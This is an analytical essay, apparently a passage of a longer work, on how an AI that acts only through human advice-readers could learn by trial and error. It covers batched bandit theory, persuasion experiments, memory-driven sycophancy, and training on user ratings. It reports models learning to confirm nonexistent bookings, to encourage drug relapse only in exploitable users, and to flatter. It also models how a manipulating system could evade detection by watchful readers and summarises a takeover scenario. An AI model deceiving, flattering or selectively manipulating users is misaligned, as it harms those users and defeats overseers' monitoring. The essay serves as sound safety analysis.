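The second round brings most of the improvement. Suppose the learner has *T* trials, tests both options equally in a first round of *n* trials, and then uses the apparent winner for the rest. It loses at most about *n* successes in the first round. That round can reveal a difference in success rate of about 1/√*n* or more, but a smaller one may go unnoticed and lose up to 1/√*n* successes on each remaining trial, or about *T*/√*n* in total. A longer first round raises the first limit and lowers the second. The two are equal when *n* is about *T*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million trials.

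With more rounds, the learner can start with a smaller test and narrow the field gradually. Gao and colleagues' procedure tries every remaining option equally often, drops the clearly worse ones after each round, and commits to the best survivor in the last round. For a million trials in three rounds, their schedule ends the first round after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000. They also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no strategy with the same number of rounds can do better if it fixes the round sizes in advance. Choosing each round's size based on earlier results improves the worst case very little.

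Minimax regret describes the hardest case, in which the gap between the options is the one that causes the most regret. Gap-dependent regret depends on the actual gap, and keeping it low takes more rounds. If one configuration always works and the other never does, a learner that sees each result as it arrives drops the bad one almost immediately. A learner on the four-round schedule must finish a first round of about 1,600 trials, about 800 of which fail. Doing nearly as well as the fully adaptive learner for every possible gap requires a small first round followed by rounds that grow by a constant factor.

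Gao and colleagues found that, for *T* trials, about log log *T* rounds are enough for the best minimax regret, while the best gap-dependent regret takes up to about log *T* rounds. Using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, that is 2.6 and 13.8 rounds for a million trials, and 3.0 and 20.7 for a billion. If the number of rounds *M* is too small, gap-dependent regret grows by a factor of about *T*^(1/*M*). For a million trials, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 32 with four and 2 with twenty. According to Esfandiari and colleagues, using one round per trial instead of a number proportional to log *T* improves regret by at most a constant factor.

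A few rounds therefore come close to full adaptivity if each contains many parallel trials and the odds stay fixed. This considerably weakens the argument about advice. An adviser whose readers report once a month could do nearly as well after four months as one that sees every result immediately, provided that it has hundreds of thousands of readers with the same problem. A laboratory study with 36,000 reactions also relied on large parallel rounds. However, someone has to pool the results. A chatbot that talks to 10,000 people separately does not learn in one conversation what happened after another unless its developer collects the outcomes and feeds them back.

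The developer wouldn't have to update the system often. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, studied problems in which the best option depends on the case and cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Over *T* rounds, their algorithm achieves the best possible regret while refitting its predictive model only about log *T* times, or log log *T* times if it knows *T* in advance. By analogy, a system that improves only when its developer updates it, a few times a year, could still learn efficiently from many users.

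In most of these results the learner picks its own schedule, but an adviser usually has to wait until its readers choose to report. In Qiao and Wu's *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), the environment decides when the learner may revise its choices. For fixed odds, the difficulty of a schedule is measured by α, the largest ratio of a round's length to the number of trials before it, and regret is at most of order √(αTK), apart from logarithms. If readers report after the first 100 trials and then not again for another 10,000, α is 100, and the bound is ten times what it would be with a steady flow of reports. If the same 10,000 trials without a report came after a million trials with reports, their ratio would be only 0.01. A long wait therefore does the most harm early, when the adviser has little evidence to rely on. Gap-dependent regret can grow faster with α, and Qiao and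 Wu constructed a case in which it grows at least as fast as α^(3/2).

Large rounds also help less if all the trials in a round are alike. *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compares strategies that work in equal rounds of *b* trials with the same strategies working one trial at a time. For two options and under mild conditions, regret over *M* rounds of *b* trials is at most *b* times the regret over *M* single trials. This upper limit corresponds to a learner that repeats each choice *b* times and uses only the first result. Similarly, if a hundred people with identical servers apply the same configuration and all get the same result, the adviser learns no more than it would from one of them.

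### One reader, a changing world and an opponent

A single reader can rarely run many trials in one round. Perchet and colleagues point out that the basic bandit problem amounts to *T* rounds with one patient each, and an assistant advising one engineer is in the same position. It is fully adaptive, since it can revise its advice after every trial, but *T* is tiny. Telling a suggestion that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes roughly 200 trials of each. At one trial a day that is more than a year, whereas 400 users could do it in one round. The shortage of trials matters less when the differences are large. If one suggestion works nine times in ten and the other once in ten, a handful of trials is enough.

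The number of options also matters. The twenty on-off settings from the earlier example allow 1,048,576 configurations. Regret can never exceed *T*, so a bound of √(*KT*) is uninformative until the number of trials exceeds the number of configurations. Far fewer trials are needed if each one also reveals something about untried configurations. If each setting speeds up or slows down the server by its own fixed amount, the assistant has only twenty numbers to estimate. Esfandiari and colleagues' bound for such linear problems contains the square root of the number of features, here twenty, and the number of options appears only inside a logarithm. An engineer with a fleet of identical test servers could then learn most of what she needs in one or two rounds. This approach fails if the settings work only in one particular combination.

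Even thousands of readers help much less when the odds change between rounds. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin before each round to decide which of two options will work throughout that round. The learner can't find out the result in time to use it, so it succeeds in about half of its trials. One option will usually win more tosses than the other, and regret is how many more successes the learner would have had by always choosing that option. With a million trials, the expected regret is 187,500 if there are four rounds, about 40,000 if there are a hundred, and about 400 if every trial has its own round.

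Esfandiari and colleagues proved that with *M* rounds the regret in the adversarial setting is at least of order *T*/*M*, however the learner divides up its trials. Getting down to √(*KT*) therefore takes at least about √(*T*/*K*) rounds, which is roughly 700 for a million trials and two options. When the learner fixes the sizes of the rounds in advance, the best achievable regret is of order

√(*T*(*K* + *T*/*M*))

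and it needs about *T*/*K* rounds. In the example that means half a million rounds, or one report for every two trials, where fixed odds required only four or five rounds.

The opponent in these theorems chooses the whole sequence of results before the learner starts, but a shop's competitors watch its prices and respond. An opponent who can respond could also choose everything in advance, so the learner needs at least as many rounds against such an opponent.

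An opponent who chooses the cases can also increase the number of rounds needed. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each case, such as a patient or a server, by *d* features that influence which option is best. When cases come at random from a bell-shaped distribution, about log log(*T*/*d*²) rounds are enough for *T* trials. When an adversary picks the cases, the paper's algorithm needs about √(*dT*) rounds, and no algorithm can manage with fewer than about √*T*. For a million trials and ten features, the number of rounds rises from two or three to about 3,200. The adversary does this by presenting cases unlike any in the reports so far, so the learner has to guess. An adviser whose users keep bringing new kinds of problem is in a similar position, even if the users mean no harm.

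Most real changes are slower than this and aren't chosen to defeat the learner. The adversarial bounds allow every pattern of change, so they are too pessimistic about gradual drift. Under drift, the difficulty depends on how far the odds move between reports. If the best server configuration changes once a quarter and a round takes a week, the adviser has about twelve rounds to find each new one. If it changes daily, every weekly report is out of date. Regret is also a weaker standard under drift, because it compares the learner with the best single option, and over a year of changes every fixed option may do poorly.

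### Failures that end the attempt

In a bandit problem, a learner whose trial fails loses one unit of reward and moves on to the next trial. In practice, a failure may also prevent further trials. A user who has followed bad advice may stop asking, and somebody who notices that a system has tried to manipulate her may report the system and have it switched off.

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *q* that somebody notices it and ends the system's access. If a failure goes unnoticed, the system tries again. A trial can therefore end the attempt in success, with probability *p*, or in exclusion, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. In every other case the system is back where it started, so its overall chance of success depends only on how these two compare:

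*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* at 1%, the system eventually succeeds about 50% of the time if *q* is 1%, and about 9% of the time if *q* is 10%. Unlimited time does not change these figures, because the system can wait through a delay but each extra trial brings another chance of exclusion.

The formula assumes that the system learns nothing from its failures. For comparison, suppose that *p* starts at 1% and doubles after each unnoticed failure until success is certain:

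| Chance *q* that a failure ends access | Overall success, *p* stays at 1% | Overall success, *p* doubles after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 59% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative. The real values of *p* and *q* are unknown, and neither is likely to stay constant, since a reader may forgive one odd suggestion and become suspicious after the third. But the table suggests that poor read-back and watchful readers reinforce each other. At a *q* of 10%, a system that learns quickly from its failures has a better than even chance of succeeding, while one that gets no usable information about them has a one in eleven chance.

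The advice channel tends to raise *q* because every trial goes through a person. When a system acts directly, a failed attempt may leave a line in a log that nobody reads. A human reader sees the request before anything happens, decides whether it makes sense, carries it out and often suffers the consequences if it goes wrong. She can also remember the last few requests and notice a pattern.

However, the engineer has to recognise that a suggestion is harmful, and if it looks like an ordinary mistake, she will probably correct it and carry on, because assistants often make mistakes. *q* is also above zero for systems that act directly, because their operators can monitor them automatically, and a careful monitor may catch more than a tired reader does.

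Parallel trials weaken the protection further. If a system makes 100 attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 63% of the time whatever *q* is, because nobody can react until the round is over. If the attempts go to 100 different readers, each reader sees only one, so nobody sees the pattern, and a reader who walks away ends the system's access only to her. Vigilance therefore protects best against strategies that need many attempts on the same person, or successes with many people at once. Against a strategy that needs only one success among many readers, vigilance helps mainly if the readers' reports reach somebody who can shut the system down for everyone before the next round.

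## What a system learns from its readers themselves

An AI system advising an engineer about a slow server may wait a day to learn whether its advice made the server faster, but it learns within seconds how she responded to the suggestion. Suppose it has to persuade her to restart the server during working hours. It cites the manual, and she answers, "not now, people are using it." It then mentions that a restart takes twenty seconds and proposes the lunch hour, and she answers, "fine." Within a minute, the system has tried two approaches and seen how well each one worked.

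A system that acts only through human readers can use trial and error most easily when it aims to change what a reader believes or decides, because her replies give it some feedback. Those replies are an imperfect guide, since people also say "good point" to end a conversation.

A reader's reactions can affect the system's next message in the same conversation, later conversations if the product has a memory, and the next version of the model if its developer trains on them.

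### Within a conversation

This feedback loop depends on the reader replying. It breaks if she reads without replying or if, as with a leaflet, she has no way to reply.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared conversations with one-way messages as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for one side, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes and contained far more argument than the message, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the replies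 from the effect of the extra text.

A later preprint suggests that the extra text matters a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI models and human persuaders argued with strangers over text, usually about British policy. In the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did, and it was more persuasive than each of its rivals.

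| Rival | Outcome | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| World-championship debaters | Attitude, 100-point scale | 6.0 points |
| Such debaters after coaching | Attitude | 4.1 points |
| AI slowed to the debaters' pace and message length | Attitude | 4.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Attitude | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 14.7 percentage points |

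At full speed the AI sent about 294 words per message, almost instantly. The slowed version sent about 55 words after a minute and a half, made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The volume of information seems to account for most of the AI's advantage, so any skill at adjusting to each reply seems to explain less of it. Personal details also added little in the 2025 experiments. Models given the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions demographic data, gained 0.43 points on average.

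The debaters' results give a rough idea of how feedback affects a human persuader. Those in the first experiment prepared with about five practice conversations each, without learning how persuasive they had been. Those in the second had a coaching tool that showed their past results, let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at key moments. The debaters' deficit was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second. Because these were separate experiments and the tool combined several aids, only part of that change can be credited to feedback on results.

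Immediate reactions also don't show how long an effect lasts. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A system that tuned its wording to immediate reactions would therefore be tuning for an effect that mostly fades. To tune for lasting changes in opinion, it would need rounds of several months, which makes the advice channel slow for that purpose. A donation or a server restart requires the reader to agree only once, so immediate reactions are the right feedback for such decisions.

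### From one conversation to the next

A chatbot without memory starts each conversation with no record of the last, which breaks the feedback loop. Developers restore it by storing notes about the user, or whole past conversations, and adding them to the prompt. Readers supply the contents, and they can break the loop again by deleting the notes where the product allows it. They can also restore the loop without a memory feature by telling the assistant what it suggested last week and how that went.

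A memory can hold outcomes ("the larger cache worked") or facts about the person. Experiments have mostly examined the personal facts, particularly whether they make models sycophantic (too ready to agree with or flatter the user). Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the student's history or a short memory profile, and a judge model checked whether the replies simply took the user's side.

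Memory profiles raised this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the raw history raised it by 25% but the profile did not, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Knowledge of the reader was not the only cause, because invented conversations that belonged to no participant also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Political explanations, however, leaned further towards a student's views only when the model could work out those views.

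In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented characters. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or at least a caveat. Placing the matching character's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different character also raised it, while long analytical text with no character in it lowered it slightly.

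In both studies, researchers supplied a fixed context and scored a single reply, so no model could try an approach on someone and adjust it at the next session. The students' histories all came from GPT 4.1 Mini, even when another model read them. The results show that a record of the reader tends to shift replies towards her, by an amount that varies considerably between models. They don't show how much a model would learn from a record of its own attempts, such as one an agent could assemble if a tool let it read its past posts and the likes they received.

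### From one version of the model to the next

Developers create the slowest feedback loop when they train a system on its users' ratings or conversation logs. They can break it by leaving out those data or by using a reward that doesn't depend on readers. Each round takes weeks or months. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model entered ChatGPT in May 2024.

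However, these rounds can be very large, and when they are, few are needed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If one user in a thousand rated one reply, a week would bring 500,000 ratings. No individual persuader could detect that one style pleases 51% of readers and another 50%. Detecting that difference takes about 20,000 ratings of each style, so a single week's ratings could settle a dozen such comparisons.

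### What training on ratings selected in simulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what this loop does when some users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
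|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Longs to do something harmful, such as return to heroin, and approves of support | To encourage it |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To confirm bookings that don't exist, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Wavers over something risky, such as skipping a vital medicine, and enjoys it if she goes ahead | To leave out the risks and nudge her on |
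| Political questions | Gives away her opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another copy of the Llama model played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini played those in the action setting, where Llama was not realistic enough. According to the 2024 version of the paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the opening situations, about 128,000 in 28 variants.

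The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In each iteration, they collected conversations with the current model, trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples, and started again with the updated model. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

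Before training, the model behaved acceptably apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations in every setting and grew more extreme as training went on. In one booking conversation, the tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model told the user her table was reserved.

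Most real users presumably don't reward encouragement to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues also tested therapy conversations in which only some of the simulated users were exploitable and the rest preferred sound advice. A memory note in the prompt hinted at the user's character. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to harm them while treating everyone else properly. It told an independent-minded chef who shouted at his staff to look into the causes of his anger. When the same chef was gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

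A small calculation shows why 2% is enough. If readers give +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they dislike, cautious advice to everyone earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Encouraging only the exploitable 2% and advising caution to the others earns 1. This gains only 0.04 over uniform caution, but the ratings contain no penalty for it. If the model can't tell the groups apart, uniform caution earns far more than uniform encouragement, so the harm depends on information about the reader, which a memory supplies. In follow-up tests with half the users exploitable, subtle differences in the opening message could be enough for the model to tell users apart. When the openings did not differ, the user's second message could be enough, although the model sometimes had more difficulty.

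The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to stop the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. It judged the conversations by a general instruction, a written list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and in another variant the vetoed conversations were used as bad examples. The vetoes often helped, but no variant was consistently best. In therapy talk and political questions they removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In booking, they stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. It told one person who was worried about subtitles that a whole weekend of films might be tiring.

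Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. On a toxic-language benchmark, where lower is better, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the untrained model. A model that had received the extra safety data scored 0.04 and still encouraged harm in therapy conversations.

The most important unknown is how many real users reward harmful replies, and how reliably, because the experiment used only simulated users. Simulated users rate every conversation and follow their instructions, whereas a real user may give a thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the advice. The conversations also end after one or two turns, before a user could arrive at a restaurant and find that she has no table. Williams and colleagues called the action setting unrealistic because users who took the risk always enjoyed it. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which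 training on real evaluators' ratings led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports a milder form of the mechanism. The experiment with simulated users shows that a simple training method will produce a model that finds and exploits users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist and the model can recognise them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

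OpenAI had a version of this problem with actual users in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

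During training, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals and makes highly scored replies more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

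The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These are largely the reactions the update had trained the model to win, so it did well. It also did well on the company's general tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. This is one company's early account of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so the account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

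Evidence on human preferences suggests that raters favor agreement too weakly for this alone to explain why AI systems learn to agree with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three data sets in which people chose between replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but the margin was only 10.6 points in one data set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits people in five countries to study their values. The preference therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think their task is. People who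 seemed closed to disagreement rewarded agreement more, and they may be the ones who most need correction.

A weak preference can still affect the result of strong optimisation if no other signal opposes it. OpenAI's account fits that reading, since the opposing signal was what failed.

### Training on measured persuasion

Researchers have trained models directly on whether readers changed their minds, as well as on ratings of whether they liked a reply. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations whose effect on the reader's opinion was known. This second model predicts, from the conversation so far, how much the reader's opinion will shift. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted shift.

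Scoring several drafts by their predicted effect and choosing the best added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched a far larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts differ less from one another. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. The models seem to have learned little from successful examples alone, whereas scoring drafts made use of the differences between better and worse ones.

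This procedure collects its feedback before the conversation that benefits from it. The reward model gets no feedback on its latest reader, but each choice it makes reflects the results from tens of thousands of earlier readers. Such results can also reach a model through its prompt. The 2025 experiments compared eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts and evidence worked best. The 2026 experiments then gave that strategy to every model that argued about policy. Those models benefited from the researchers' trial and error without having been trained on the outcomes.

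Simulated readers speed up trial and error further. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters against simulated listeners and reports significant gains, though frontier models remained more persuasive. A simulated listener can also provide feedback that a person won't. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues question the listener model after every turn and read its answers from its internal probabilities, which gives the persuader a reward at each step instead of one at the end. Neither paper shows how well such training transfers to people.

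Optimising for persuasion can make a system less accurate, and readers don't correct this. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.22 points. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). A system can therefore learn quickly from readers whether it changed their beliefs, but learn little about whether its claims were true. The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of the transcripts from these experiments private, partly because conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuaders.

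### Selection without a plan

A defender of the original argument can reply that the developer runs the training loops, and that the model doesn't choose the trials, receive the ratings or keep a record of either, so an adviser still can't experiment on its readers.

Whether a model intends to manipulate its readers makes little difference to them. Replies vary by chance, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely, so it selects whatever works on readers, intended or not. In the simulated-user experiments, KTO started from a model that behaved well, the only exploration came from random sampling, and no attacker was involved. When Williams and colleagues let the trained models reason on a hidden scratchpad, a few passages were consistent with strategic manipulation. Mostly the models produced justifications for whatever the training had rewarded, although the training had not included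 any written reasoning. A developer who checks a model's reasoning for a plan to manipulate may therefore find only weak justifications for bad advice.

The reply has more force against a different worry, that a system might pursue a hidden aim through its readers. Training on ratings selects for approval, so it would help such a system only to the extent that replies serving the aim also pleased people. The developer also decides when each round of training happens, can inspect the data and can withdraw the result. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone within four days of launch, which individual readers couldn't have done. But that sycophancy was noticeable to many people. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a developer who checks random conversations will find about 49 normal ones for every bad one, and one who looks at averages may miss the problem.

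Training on ratings can also teach a model to use feedback within a conversation. In the follow-up test where exploitable and ordinary users opened in the same way, the model learned over many iterations to tell them apart by their second message. After training, it needs no further ratings to do this, only that message, which arrives within seconds.

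## Strategies that need few or no trials

A system that gets no feedback on results can still succeed if it never needs to correct its plan. For example, an assistant that tells the engineer to restore the server from a working copy does not need her reply. A plan can succeed without outcome feedback if other people have already gathered the facts, if a computer can check the answer before anybody acts on it, if the plan works whatever the reader's situation, or if the reader makes the corrections herself. How many plans meet one of these conditions depends partly on how capable the system is, and people disagree sharply about how much a very capable system could achieve this way.

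### Known facts and checkable answers

When the engineer asks how to restart the server, the assistant needs no trial, because thousands of people have restarted the same software and some of them wrote down how. Their notes are feedback that others have already collected. In the chip-design tests, searching such notes raised the success rate by 49 points. The notes fail when the reader's case differs from the recorded ones, for example because she runs an older version, and nobody notices.

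The amount of writing about a task can be a poor guide to how much a system can learn from it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks people have left descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps themselves. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His main exception is computer code, where the text is the work itself. Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, and he supports this one with examples, not measurements.

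Programs can check some kinds of answers before a reader sees them. If a proof is written in a formal language, for example, a program can check every step. A system can try a million proofs this way and show its reader only the one that passes. In the earlier example of twenty on-off settings, finding the single working combination by trial took well over a thousand years at one attempt a day. If the source code contains the rule that decides which combination works, a program testing a thousand combinations a second can check all 1,048,576 against that rule in under 18 minutes.

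Trials of this kind reveal what the system's information already implies but add no new information. The essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game, and once she knows the structure of an environment, playing around in it teaches her nothing more. The same principle applies to Go, though Go is too complicated to understand at a glance. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could do this because the rules determine who has won every finished game.

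Outside games and mathematics, somebody has to write the test, and it may leave out what people want. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, grades proposed repairs automatically. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs it accepts. Similarly, a program can prove that a server configuration obeys every rule in the manual, but checking whether the manual is right requires trying the configuration on the server.

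### Plans that work from every starting state

In computer science, planning without observation is called conformant planning. The planner must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state and for every uncertain effect of the actions. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) traces it to Goldman and Boddy in 1996. In the standard example, dunking a bomb in a toilet makes it harmless, but only if the toilet isn't blocked, and the planner doesn't know whether it is. Flushing first and then dunking works either way, so the planner doesn't need to check.

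The same solution works for the earlier example of the two repair scripts. Instead of waiting for the engineer's one-word report before choosing one, the assistant could tell her to run both in turn, and the server would end up healthy. This works only because the wrong script does no harm. No such plan works for the dial, because a turn that suits one position is wrong for every other.

A conformant planner tracks the belief state, the set of all states that are still possible. In the server example, the belief state starts with eight faults. The database script reduces it to "healthy or one of four memory faults", and the memory script reduces it to "healthy". *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) describes the task as finding a path from the initial belief state to one in which the goal holds in every remaining state. This is difficult because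 there can be so many belief states. Eight states have 255 non-empty subsets, and for 1,048,576 states the number of subsets has more than 300,000 digits.

Even checking a finished plan is hard, because the checker has to consider every possible starting state, whereas an ordinary plan needs to work from only one. According to *Answer Set Planning* (2022), deciding whether a conformant plan of reasonable length exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of questions of the form "is there a plan such that, for every starting state, it succeeds?". Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that such questions are harder than ordinary planning questions, which lack the "for every". A planner without feedback therefore has to make up for the missing observations with more computation.

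A conformant plan covers only the states on the planner's list, though, so it fails on a ninth fault that nobody thought of. Many problems, such as the dial, have no conformant plan, and where one exists, it may include many steps that turn out to be unnecessary. A reader who suspects the database may reasonably refuse to run the memory script if it means an hour without service.

### Leaving the adapting to the reader

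An assistant can also write instructions that depend on what the reader finds. It might tell the engineer to restart the server and read the log, raise the connection limit if requests are waiting, shrink the cache if memory runs out, and repeat until pages load within a second. The engineer then works in a closed loop, adjusting the server after each result, even though the assistant works in an open loop and sees none of the results.

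Suppose a user can find out which of eight faults her server has by answering three yes-or-no questions. The assistant can cover every case by writing a plan with seven questions and eight remedies, of which she reads only three questions and one remedy. Her final action then shares 3 bits of information with the state of the server, the maximum possible, although the assistant has received none of them. A full plan for twenty questions would need over a million remedies, but if she can check each setting separately, twenty lines are enough. A single instruction such as "raise the limit until no requests are waiting" can cover any number of rounds.

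Plans that branch on what the reader observes weaken the argument that advice gives a system poor feedback, because poor feedback matters less when the reader can correct course alone. To do so, she must be able to make the observations and recognise the results, and the plan's author must have foreseen the cases. She can also read every branch before she starts, which an observer of a fast-acting agent can't do. To use her for a hidden purpose, a system would have to write branches that serve that purpose and still make sense to her in terms of the stated one.

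### Foresight in place of feedback

A planner that can't observe has to anticipate each obstacle before the plan begins, instead of dealing with obstacles as they come up. How much this matters depends on how well the planner predicts. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must work, and each step as written has the same probability of working. With feedback, the system sees when a step fails and gets one more attempt at it, with the same probability of success.

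| Chance that a step works as written | Plan succeeds without feedback | Plan succeeds with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | over 99.99% |

With unlimited retries, a system in any of these rows would eventually succeed. The lack of feedback therefore lowers the probability of success by nearly 100 percentage points in the first two rows and by only two in the last. These probabilities are invented, and they assume that failures are independent and don't prevent another attempt. Real failures may not be independent, because a single wrong assumption about the server can make several steps fail.

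Having few or no trials limits weak systems most. A strong system can anticipate obstacles and include responses to them in its plan, and the reader follows whichever applies. But a system that can write a complete plan for something like a fusion power station has already done much of the reasoning that an agent would do while carrying it out. Its developers should not take its success as an adviser as a sign that it would be harmless as an agent.

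### History and human hands

The essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) introduced many readers to the debate about how far foresight can go. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the organisation that Karnofsky declined to recommend, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky claims that a system much smarter than people would need less evidence than they do to reach the same idea. In his scenario, such a system acts almost entirely through text and other people's hands. It orders custom-made biological material by email and persuades an unsuspecting person to combine it. This produces microscopic machinery that eventually kills everybody, and every step works the first time.

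Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objects that people have never developed a truly new technology with few or no trials. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful prototype, and mass-produced aircraft took another 23. Sokolsky counts 63 years from a proof-of-concept submarine to one that sank a warship, and 36 from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine. Faster projects built on decades of earlier work. Moderna, for example, made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after the virus's sequence became available.

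These intervals include years when few people were trying. A commenter on Sokolsky's post points out that nobody was pressing hard to build submarines for much of their 63 years, and suggests counting from when deliberate work began. The end points are also debatable. Another commenter notes that some 200,000 aircraft had served by the end of the First World War, long before Sokolsky's date for mass production. Sokolsky also counts 40 years from relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered uranium fission, on which the bomb depends, only in 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. The history supports the weaker claim that new technologies have required many experiments, but it doesn't show how many of them a better planner could have skipped.

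Sokolsky's argument about hands applies more directly to systems that give advice. Until a system has reliable machines of its own, people must build and test everything for it, at human speed. He gives the example of a pencil, whose graphite, wood, lacquer and rubber come from supply chains that employ millions of people, and estimates that a system would need at least 30 years to replace human labour. He still expects a hostile system to win eventually. Automated laboratories would relieve part of this bottleneck. One commenter agrees that trial and error is necessary but doubts that it would have to be as slow for an AI as it is for people. The commenter thinks a system with willing human collaborators could speed up research considerably, but that having to work in secret might be a big constraint.

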